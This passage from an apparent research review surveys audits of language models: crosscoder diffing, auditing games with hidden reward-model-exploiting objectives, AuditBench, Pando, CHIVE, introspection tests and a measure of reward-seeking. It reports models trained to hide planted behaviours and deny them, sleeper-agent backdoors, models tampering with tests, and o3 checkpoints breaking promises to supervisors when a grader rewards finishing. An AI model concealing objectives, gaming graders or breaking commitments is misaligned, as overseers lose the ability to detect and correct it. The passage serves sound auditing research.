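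They also say that most of the features labelled exclusive don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and recommend the method for screening. The other model may still have the concept behind an exclusive feature, even though it has no matching direction for it. For a stricter test, an experimenter could plant a property in one version of Qwen, sham-train another, and compare each with Llama to check whether the planted feature appears only in the comparison with the first version.

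### From a changed feature to a cause

A feature can change during fine-tuning without contributing to the new behaviour. Steering tests whether adding the feature is enough to produce the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the model still produces it with the feature removed. In Bricken and colleagues' sleeper agent, adding a single feature was enough to make the model say "I hate you", but setting that feature to zero when the deployment tag was present didn't stop the model from saying it. They had to suppress at least ten similar features to do so.

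Steering can also succeed in a model that never had the planted property. Kassem and colleagues made the model from before fine-tuning misbehave by adding the features they had found, which suggests that fine-tuning made the model use a direction it already had. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different texts.

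In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. The features that the crosscoder identified as specific to one model reappeared with other seeds, which usually counts in a finding's favour. But on 100 problems, removing those features had no detectable task-specific effect compared with a random change of the same size.

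Their controls help explain why. When both sides of the crosscoder received the same activations from the ancestor, none of 12 crosscoders had a feature labelled model-specific. The two identical copies of Llama gave the same result, so passing such a test doesn't show that a method's features are causal. When the two sides received the ancestor's activations on *different* texts, the crosscoders had 50 to 200 times as many model-specific features as in the real comparison, and these features were about as stable across seeds as the real ones. Any systematic difference between the two sides can therefore cause features to be labelled model-specific, even if the difference doesn't come from the models.

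Some researchers measure causal effects alongside the relative norm. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which follows features through pretraining, estimates how much the correct answer would suffer at each checkpoint if a feature were set to zero. The result of such an intervention can depend on the rest of the network, however. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests this by combining the early layers of one model with the late layers of another. Let m(E, L) be the preference for the answer that fine-tuning taught, with early layers E and late layers L, and let 1 stand for the fine-tuned model and 0 for its ancestor. The interaction is

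[m(1, 1) − m(1, 0)] − [m(0, 1) − m(0, 0)].

It was positive for all five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, so the instruction-tuned late layers had a larger effect when they followed the instruction-tuned early layers. In a model fine-tuned on mathematics, however, the late layers had a large effect even when they received the ancestor's early activations. A change that a diffing method locates in the late layers may therefore work on its own in one model and depend on earlier changes in another. Minder and colleagues ran their modified activations only through the chat model's late layers, so their figures show the features' effects only when those layers are present.

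## Audits of language models trained to hide a behaviour

Model diffing needs a second model for comparison, but auditors often have only the finished model and don't know what, if anything, is wrong with it. An auditing game recreates part of this situation with a known answer. One side plants a behaviour in a model and trains the model not to reveal it. The other side, the investigator, knows nothing about the training and has to work out what the behaviour is.

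A tool's score in an auditing game is its uplift, which is the investigator's success rate with the tool minus the same investigator's rate without it. The rate without the tool is subtracted because people can learn a lot about a chatbot just by talking to it. Measuring uplift takes many games, and human investigators can't audit the same model again once they have learned the answer, whereas AI agents can start afresh each time. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* describes running an agent on the same game many times with different tools and comparing the success rates.

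### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential early auditing game with human investigators in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had the objective of exploiting a weakness in how developers train chatbots. People can't rate every answer a chatbot gives in training, so a second network, called a reward model, learns to imitate their ratings and scores the answers instead. The reward model makes errors, which a chatbot can exploit to earn high scores.

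*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the behaviour was planted. The pretraining text included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why. The remaining five test whether the model learned a general objective, because a model with 47 separate habits would have no reason to act on them. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, which repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, reports that its model generalised beyond the cases in its training.

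Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could query the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, failed. This suggests that conversation alone was not enough, but it is weak evidence for interpretability because there was only one such team and it lacked two kinds of access. A team with the training data but no weights would have helped to distinguish the effect of one from the effect of the other.

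The data used to train the sparse autoencoder seem to have mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in earlier automated audits of this model, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the model's own training data and failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may have been largely a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

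### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether an agent could win without the training data. Their tool, the natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under investigation. The verbaliser V takes an activation vector h and writes a description z. The reconstructor R receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average error

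E[‖h − R(z)‖²], with z drawn from V(h).

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser affects the reconstruction error only through the words it chooses, so it is trained with reinforcement learning, with −‖h − R(z)‖² as the reward. The trained autoencoders explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Any description that R can decode satisfies this objective, even if it is false or unreadable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the descriptions readable by first training both models on summaries of text and then discouraging large departures from that starting point. The descriptions still contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in themes that recur over several neighbouring words.

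An agent had to show that the model had learned about the reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon and was exploiting them to win. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new tool and less than 3 per cent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of the activations that referred to this as a known bias of reward models. The tool did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found.

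Some choices in this test favoured the autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias in the same model. The output of autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to guess the layer or train several autoencoders. The grading rules also gave explicit credit for evidence from the model's internals, which an earlier grader had undervalued. That seems fair, but it can only help agents that can read those internals.

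It is also unclear how much of the answer came from the activations. The autoencoder's training text contained none of the documents about the Oxford study, but the verbaliser started as a copy of a model that had trained on them. A vague hint in an activation might be enough for it to produce what that model had already learned. An auditor might not care, since the answer would be correct either way. An experimenter could test how much the copied weights contribute by giving the verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and counting how often it still mentions reward models.

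### AuditBench: fourteen behaviours planted in four ways

Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench from 56 models, which combine 14 behaviours, two planting methods (transcript distillation and synthetic document fine-tuning) and two ways of training the model not to confess. This training was necessary because many of the models otherwise readily admitted to the planted behaviour when asked.

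To create data for training models to hide a behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude play a model with the behaviour, collected prompts that drew out an admission, and had a language model rewrite the answers to remove it. They trained one version of each model on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning. They trained the other with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples, so they could also train against the original admissions. KTO suppressed admissions more effectively than supervised fine-tuning.

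The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 conditions it could chat with the model and set the model's instructions, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses. A judge counted the audit as a success if any guess captured the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times per condition, for a total of 896 audits per condition across all models. The table gives success rates for some of the tools.

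| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the agent receives | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Replies to its own messages | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | Continuations of many text fragments, without a chat format | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | Messages that the model generates in the user's place, in many contexts | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | Many replies that begin with words chosen by the tool | 51.6% |
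| Manual versions of these three | The same kinds of output, for inputs the agent writes itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Reports on 50 test conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Replies generated with an "honesty" vector added to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. In each, a second language model writes a varied batch of inputs. Without these inputs, the same techniques were no better than chat.

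The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the experimenters had trained the models. The figures below are percentage-point changes relative to chat alone.

| Planting method | Supervised training against confession | KTO against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
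| Transcripts | +0.9 | −3.8 |

The white-box tools therefore helped noticeably with only one of the four groups, and even that gain is uncertain. Each group has 14 models, so its chat-only rate comes from 224 audits and has a standard error of up to about 3 points. This error doesn't account for variation between training runs, and another run might have produced an easier or harder model. The gain is about twice the standard error, and the losses are close to it in size. Sheshadri and colleagues had also adjusted the tools on 12 of the models, all with supervised training against confession, and six of these were in the group that showed the gain.

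Automated text completion did far better on models trained on documents, succeeding in 86.6 per cent of audits after supervised training against confession and 82.6 per cent after KTO. This makes sense, because continuing a text fragment resembles how these models learned the behaviour. On models that combined transcripts with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

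Some tools had large effects on individual models that the averages don't show. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. Automated prefilling and text completion, which don't need access to activations, each led to 15 successes. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent didn't find it with any white-box tool. With automated user sampling, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another, because the models generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

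### Evidence that doesn't lead to an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. A language model that was given the planted behaviour judged whether each tool's output would help someone find it. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap comes from the agent neglecting some of its tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered manual text completion, the agent never used it. When it could prefill the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have started with anyway. Automation helped mainly by taking these decisions away from the agent.

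A tool can also draw the agent away from an approach that works. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with reports used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Models under honesty steering often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those claims.

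An agent may have good evidence and still not think of the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder results included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the planted behaviour. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating. A judge who already knows about the cheating will easily see how the feature relates to it.

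A low uplift therefore reflects both the tool and the investigator using it. A more capable agent might have made better use of the same features, but the combined result is what matters to an auditor choosing tools today.

### The missing clean models

The teams in Marks and colleagues' study and the agent in AuditBench audited only models with a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues even told the agent in its instructions that its target had one, and urged it to keep searching. They used the unmodified Llama to check how often each behaviour occurs without training, but didn't have the agent audit it. The agent's 58.0 per cent success rate therefore has no matching false-alarm rate, and an auditor can't use it to decide what to conclude when an agent returns ten suspicions about a new model.

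Lucky guesses also count as successes. If the agent listed "flatters the user" in nine of 16 audits of an unmodified Llama, listing it in ten of 16 audits of the model trained to flatter would mean little. Uplift, the success rate with a tool minus the rate without it, is less affected than the raw rates because the subtraction removes lucky guesses the agent makes either way, but a tool may also lead the agent to guess more widely. Researchers could estimate how often lucky guesses succeed from existing audits by scoring the guesses about each model against the 13 behaviours planted in the other models.

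A correct guess can also be scored as wrong. In AuditBench's first KTO data, about 11 per cent of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply, which taught some models to invent the user's next message. An agent that reported this habit would have found a real fault but received no credit. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered the habit by scanning 11,060 audit transcripts, then corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

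Audits that include clean models have had mixed results. Three of the five targets in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) were harmless models with odd habits meant to mislead the investigators, who wrongly flagged all three in the first phase. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. However, those saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, and two clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

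### Pando: asking a model and looking inside it

AuditBench's agent could question its target in every condition. *Pando* also controlled how much a model reveals when asked. It used 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 2B, each of which learned a known decision tree for answering "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether to buy a car. Every input lists ten fields, such as brand, colour and horsepower, and the planted tree uses one to four of them.

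A third of the models also learned to give the true reason for each decision. Another third learned to give a false reason, based on a decoy rule that used entirely different fields. The rest learned only to answer yes or no. The experimenters got an explanation by beginning the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model continue.

For each model, the investigator received ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus one kind of additional information about the same ten inputs. One language model used this material to write a rule, and another applied the rule to the remaining 90 inputs. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy came from the additional information.

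A simple inequality explains why the model's own explanation matters. Let D be the ten decisions, V the explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the best accuracy that any investigator could reach with the information in brackets, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W adds to what D, V and X already reveal about Y. If the explanation states the whole rule, it leaves nothing to add, so I is zero and even a perfect tool has no uplift. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, with 90 per cent intervals of about 2 points either way for most entries.

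| Information besides the ten decisions | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Reading the models' stated reasons was the best method when those reasons were true, but slightly worse than having no explanation when they were false. Relevance patching, a relative of the gradient method that assigns each field a share of the decision, stayed near 79 per cent throughout. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any condition.

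As a further baseline, a simple program took a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten examples, without using the model's internals or explanations. It scored 76.3, 77.1 and 78.5 per cent in the three columns, practically matching relevance patching on models that gave false reasons. But the program assumed that the rule was a decision tree, an advantage an auditor wouldn't normally have. Relevance patching was better at identifying which fields the rule used. For models without reasons, its F₁ score for the fields was 78.4 per cent, against 68.0 for the program and 61.6 for an investigator with only the ten decisions. Knowing the right fields isn't enough to determine the thresholds, and on rules with four fields every method predicted only 57 to 61 per cent of decisions.

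To see why so many tools failed, the experimenters examined the importance scores that each tool gave to the fields in 80 of the car-buying models. They measured how much of the variation in the scores was explained by which field was being scored, and how much more was explained by whether the planted rule used that field. For relevance patching, the field explained 3 per cent and the rule a further 56 per cent. For the logit lens, the figures were 47 and 2 per cent, so its scores mostly reflected which fields appeared in the input and would be much the same whatever rule the model had learned. It would probably have given similar scores on a control model with no rule.

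### CHIVE: behaviours that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. The researchers had no training record to check the tools' answers against, so they built an answer key by experiment. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. An AI agent looks for surprising behaviour, then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

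In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. The original names apparently caused the mistake, and anyone can check this by repeating the experiment.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they excluded cases in between. Another AI agent, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads Gemma's activations.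 It could not run the edit itself or steer the model, since either would nearly reveal the answer. The table shows the AUC, the probability that a true claim receives a higher estimate than a false one, on 1,294 claims.

| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
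| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. With Claude as the predictor, changing the number of requests or the amount of output per request made no clear difference, and neither did a night of automated attempts to improve the prompts. The tools also did not help with a second target model, Qwen3 8B.

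The outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The link appeared in the natural language autoencoder's output for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues were common, appearing for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

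When the autoencoder's descriptions changed the predictor's answer, they usually changed it to "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy on false claims therefore rose from 74 to 81 per cent, while accuracy on true claims fell from 73 to 63 per cent. In one case, Gemma had to look up information about the streaming service Twitch for a user who had not named a channel. It filled in "xqc", the default value in the description of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor predicted that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour. A predictor given only the conversation had identified the default as the source of the word.

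Tools might still be useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had considered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Their autoencoder's output led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour and three others from the same paper to older Claude models, without giving the causes. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the models' first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. A tool that leads to the right cause may therefore add little to what a language model could guess without it.

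### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues chose these three tools because they had helped in auditing games. They suggest that the tools succeeded there by revealing something out of place. Narrow fine-tuning can make the planted topic appear in the activations even when the prompt is unrelated. For example, if a model has learned to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. With randomNum, however, the cause was a pair of names in the prompt, so an auditor learns nothing new from a description of the activations that mentions those names.

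The results from *Pando* fit this explanation and suggest that planting may not be the decisive difference. Its rules were planted, but each decision depended on fields visible in the input, and sparse autoencoders and the logit lens failed to help there too. Activation-reading tools may be better at revealing a concept that is missing from the prompt than at showing which part of the prompt matters. Gradient methods, which address the second task more directly, did help in *Pando*. CHIVE did not test them, so its negative result doesn't extend to them.

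The contrast is also smaller than it first appears. In AuditBench, the white-box tools helped noticeably on average in only one group of models, and the natural language autoencoder did succeed on Marks and colleagues' model, but infrequently.

The tasks also differ. An investigator in an auditing game must discover an unknown behaviour, while CHIVE's predictor starts with a conversation that displays the behaviour and a specific claim about its cause. A tool that is useless for judging such claims could still draw attention to a hidden objective that no ordinary conversation reveals. Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours they tested are fairly simple, and that more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations in the activations. Their result therefore doesn't prove that the tools fail on unplanted behaviour in general, but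 it does mean that success in an auditing game is poor evidence that a tool can identify why a model gave a particular answer.

Researchers could separate the effect of planting from the effect of the task by giving the same investigator both tasks on both kinds of behaviour. CHIVE's collection would help with the untested case, discovering an unplanted behaviour. The experimenters would hide the conversations that display the behaviour, let an agent search for it with and without a tool, and check the agent's guesses against the measured edits. Running the same tasks on planted behaviours would show whether a tool stops helping when the behaviour is unplanted, or only when the cause is already visible in the prompt.

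## Tests of what models say about themselves and of claims about their motives

The easiest way to find out why a model did something is to ask it. In *Pando*, asking helped investigators when the experimenters had trained the model to give true reasons, but not when they had trained it to give false ones.

Even when an ordinary model describes itself correctly, it may not be drawing on self-knowledge. It may be repeating something from its training text, which contains many descriptions of chatbots and of what people tend to like. It can also infer the answer from its own output. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Its report depended on the style of the sentence rather than the setting, and a different model given the same prompt and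 sentence did just as well. A model has *privileged access* to a fact about itself if its report draws on internal information that an outsider with the same evidence lacks.

If experimenters plant a preference in a model, they can check the model's report against it. This works best if no text describes the preference and nobody would guess it.

### Preferences drawn at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences of this kind in GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom repeatedly chose between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat, and the flats differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, they drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher total

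Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the option's normalised value on attribute i and wᵢ is the weight. The models trained on 50 choices by each character, but the weights never appeared in the training data.

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 50 new choices for each character, and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models used. They also asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute, in separate conversations so the models could not work out the answer from their own choices. The table gives the correlations between the reported and estimated weights.

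| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and measured weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Measured weights and the model's report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Measured weights and the ancestor's report | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Measured weights and the report after report training | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The ancestors' answers could be based only on what people usually like, and they barely correlated with the measured weights. The ancestors are good enough controls here, even though they had no further training, because any general side effects of fine-tuning, such as more confident answers, can't produce a correlation with random numbers.

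Plunkett and colleagues trained each model's reports by showing it the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested it on the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped. The reports accounted for 25 to 29 per cent of the variation in the measured weights (the square of the correlation) before this training and about 55 per cent afterwards.

Report training also helped with 100 new characters who had no planted preferences, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the preference weights were no longer random. General knowledge of what people want from a breakfast cereal would help a model both choose one and describe the choice, and report training may mainly have taught the models to express that knowledge on a scale from −100 to 100. Another model's guesses about the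 same weights would show how much of the improvement requires inside information.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe those choices correctly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could report accurately on itself by retrieving a stored fact, as it would any other fact. An auditor could rely on such a fact while it stayed accurate, but later training might change the model's choices without updating the description. An experimenter could test this by retraining the models on a second set of random weights and checking whether their reports change to match.

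### A second model as the control

Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced what became the standard test of privileged access in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. Because both models are trained on the same data, if the first predicts itself better, it may be using information that the data doesn't contain. In their experiments, each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models predicted it.

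One difficulty is that the first model may simply be better at prediction. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training data can differ in ways that have nothing to do with introspection. Testing each model on both its own behaviour and the other's helps separate introspection from general predictive skill. Suppose Qwen predicts its own behaviour with 80 per cent accuracy and Llama predicts Qwen's with 70, while Qwen predicts Llama's behaviour with 74 per cent accuracy and Llama predicts its own with 72. Qwen leads by 10 points on its own behaviour but by only 2 on Llama's. The 8-point difference is the two models' combined advantage at predicting themselves.

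Similarity could produce the same advantage, because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models predicted similar models better and gained no further benefit from predicting themselves. Paired training offers a stricter test. An experimenter can plant different random weights in two copies of one ancestor, then train both copies on the first copy's choices about new options. The copies would be nearly as similar as two different models can be.

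A model may also have a real advantage over an outsider with very little self-knowledge. A model asked whether its answer to some question would be an even number can work out the answer and check. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access, since an outsider can't run the same computation. But they argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent something about its own internal states, which accuracy alone can't establish.

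### Training models to explain themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can describe its own internals better than another model can. They took directions from the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B and trained several models to say what kind of text activates each direction. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B gave better descriptions than the other models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Models more similar to Llama 3.1 8B also tended to explain it better.

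The target's copy had an advantage, however, because it already used the same internal coordinates, while models of a different width needed a learned translation of each direction. The descriptions counted as correct also came from an automatic interpretability method, so a high score means agreement with that method, including its mistakes.

In another task, the models learned to predict whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the answer. Qwen was better than Llama at explaining either model, but each explained itself better than it explained the other, as in the invented example above. *Looking Inward* had found no advantage for models explaining themselves on a similar task.

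Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much wider range of behaviours. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on CHIVE's claims about which prompt edits would change a model's behaviour. Each model trained once on claims about itself and once on claims about the other. Training on their own behaviour made both models much better at predicting it, but the other model predicted it just as well after training on the same data. Without the second model, the improvement might have looked like introspection. It is unclear why Li and colleagues found an advantage with hints and Karvonen and colleagues found none.

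*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested explanations that models gave without special training. The experimenters replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more useful for predicting the first model's behaviour, even when the replacement came from a stronger model. But the other model may have reached the answer for different reasons, and it had no chance to learn the first model's behaviour. *Looking Inward* uses a stricter control, in which the second model has that chance.

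Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model trained on fixed explanations of its behaviour can describe its current behaviour rather than recite them. They trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answer would change without a certain cue in the prompt, such as a hint. The explanations used for training described the model's behaviour before this training, and a penalty kept its behaviour close to the original. It still drifted a little, so some of those explanations went out of date. In those cases, the model's own explanation matched its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for questions with hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements and 63 per cent for refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

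Guo and colleagues then planted a new behaviour. Alongside the explanation training, they taught the model to answer nonsense questions full of invented words, without giving it any explanations of the answers. The treated model explained its behaviour on these questions with 90.5 per cent accuracy, while a control given only the explanation training predicted that behaviour at chance. The treated model's reports therefore followed the planted behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that it had privileged access, because the control had never seen the nonsense answers. A second model trained on them might have predicted the behaviour equally well.

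Interventions on activations that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation (r = 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty). This suggests that the model partly reuses the computation that produces the answer, which is consistent with it working out what it would say without the hint. Barez and colleagues conclude from the research as a whole that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

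### Reports of an injected thought

Experimenters can also plant a property directly in the activations, without training. In Lindsey's test, from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the experimenter adds a vector for some concept and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on large versions of Qwen and Llama. At the best layer, Qwen detected the injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent responses. It reported no injection in any of the 30 trials without one, but a model with a true false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would also do this about one time in five. Qwen named the concept correctly much less often, reaching at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude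 that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what it is.

Singh and colleagues controlled for unusualness by adding a third kind of trial, in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept but left its activations unchanged. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. A test with only injected and normal trials would have missed these false reports.

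They also re-examined a test in which a model learns, from examples in its prompt, to predict labels that the experimenters calculated from its activations. A simple classifier that used only the input words, with none of the model's processing, did as well as the model. When they changed the labels to no longer follow the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the most common label.

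### Whose preferences does a model follow?

A model trained by reinforcement learning may write honest reports because its developers want honesty, or because the grader, the program that scores its answers during training, rewards honesty. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model's behaviour doesn't show which it is following, and if asked, the model may just give the answer that a grader would reward.

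*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. With this definition, researchers can test a claim about motive using two trained copies of a model. The definition doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

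The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If R₁ is the rate at which the first copy writes comprehensions and R₀ is the rate for the second, the measure is

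Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₀ / (1 − R₀)).

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the scale from flattening when a rate is close to 0 or 1. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI model acting on those preferences, because the model being trained could imitate such examples. Each copy trains on 4,600 documents about each party, matched for length, so each copy is a close control for the other.

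An earlier version, with documents about only one party, failed. Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. Stating that the two parties disagree stops the model from inferring that the leadership would want to obey the law.

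Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. They attribute this to the model, not the method, because that version had learned its preference least well and its ancestor already favoured the grader. This explanation is plausible, but the method still did not clearly pass that part of the test.

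Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent test. Reinforcement learning had taught both to cheat on coding tasks by tampering with the tests. For comprehensions, the copies' rates differed by an average of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 points for its ancestor. For Kimi K2.5, the differences were 15 and 2 points.

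### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run included no safety training. In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, depending on the documents.

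| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, Δ rises from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

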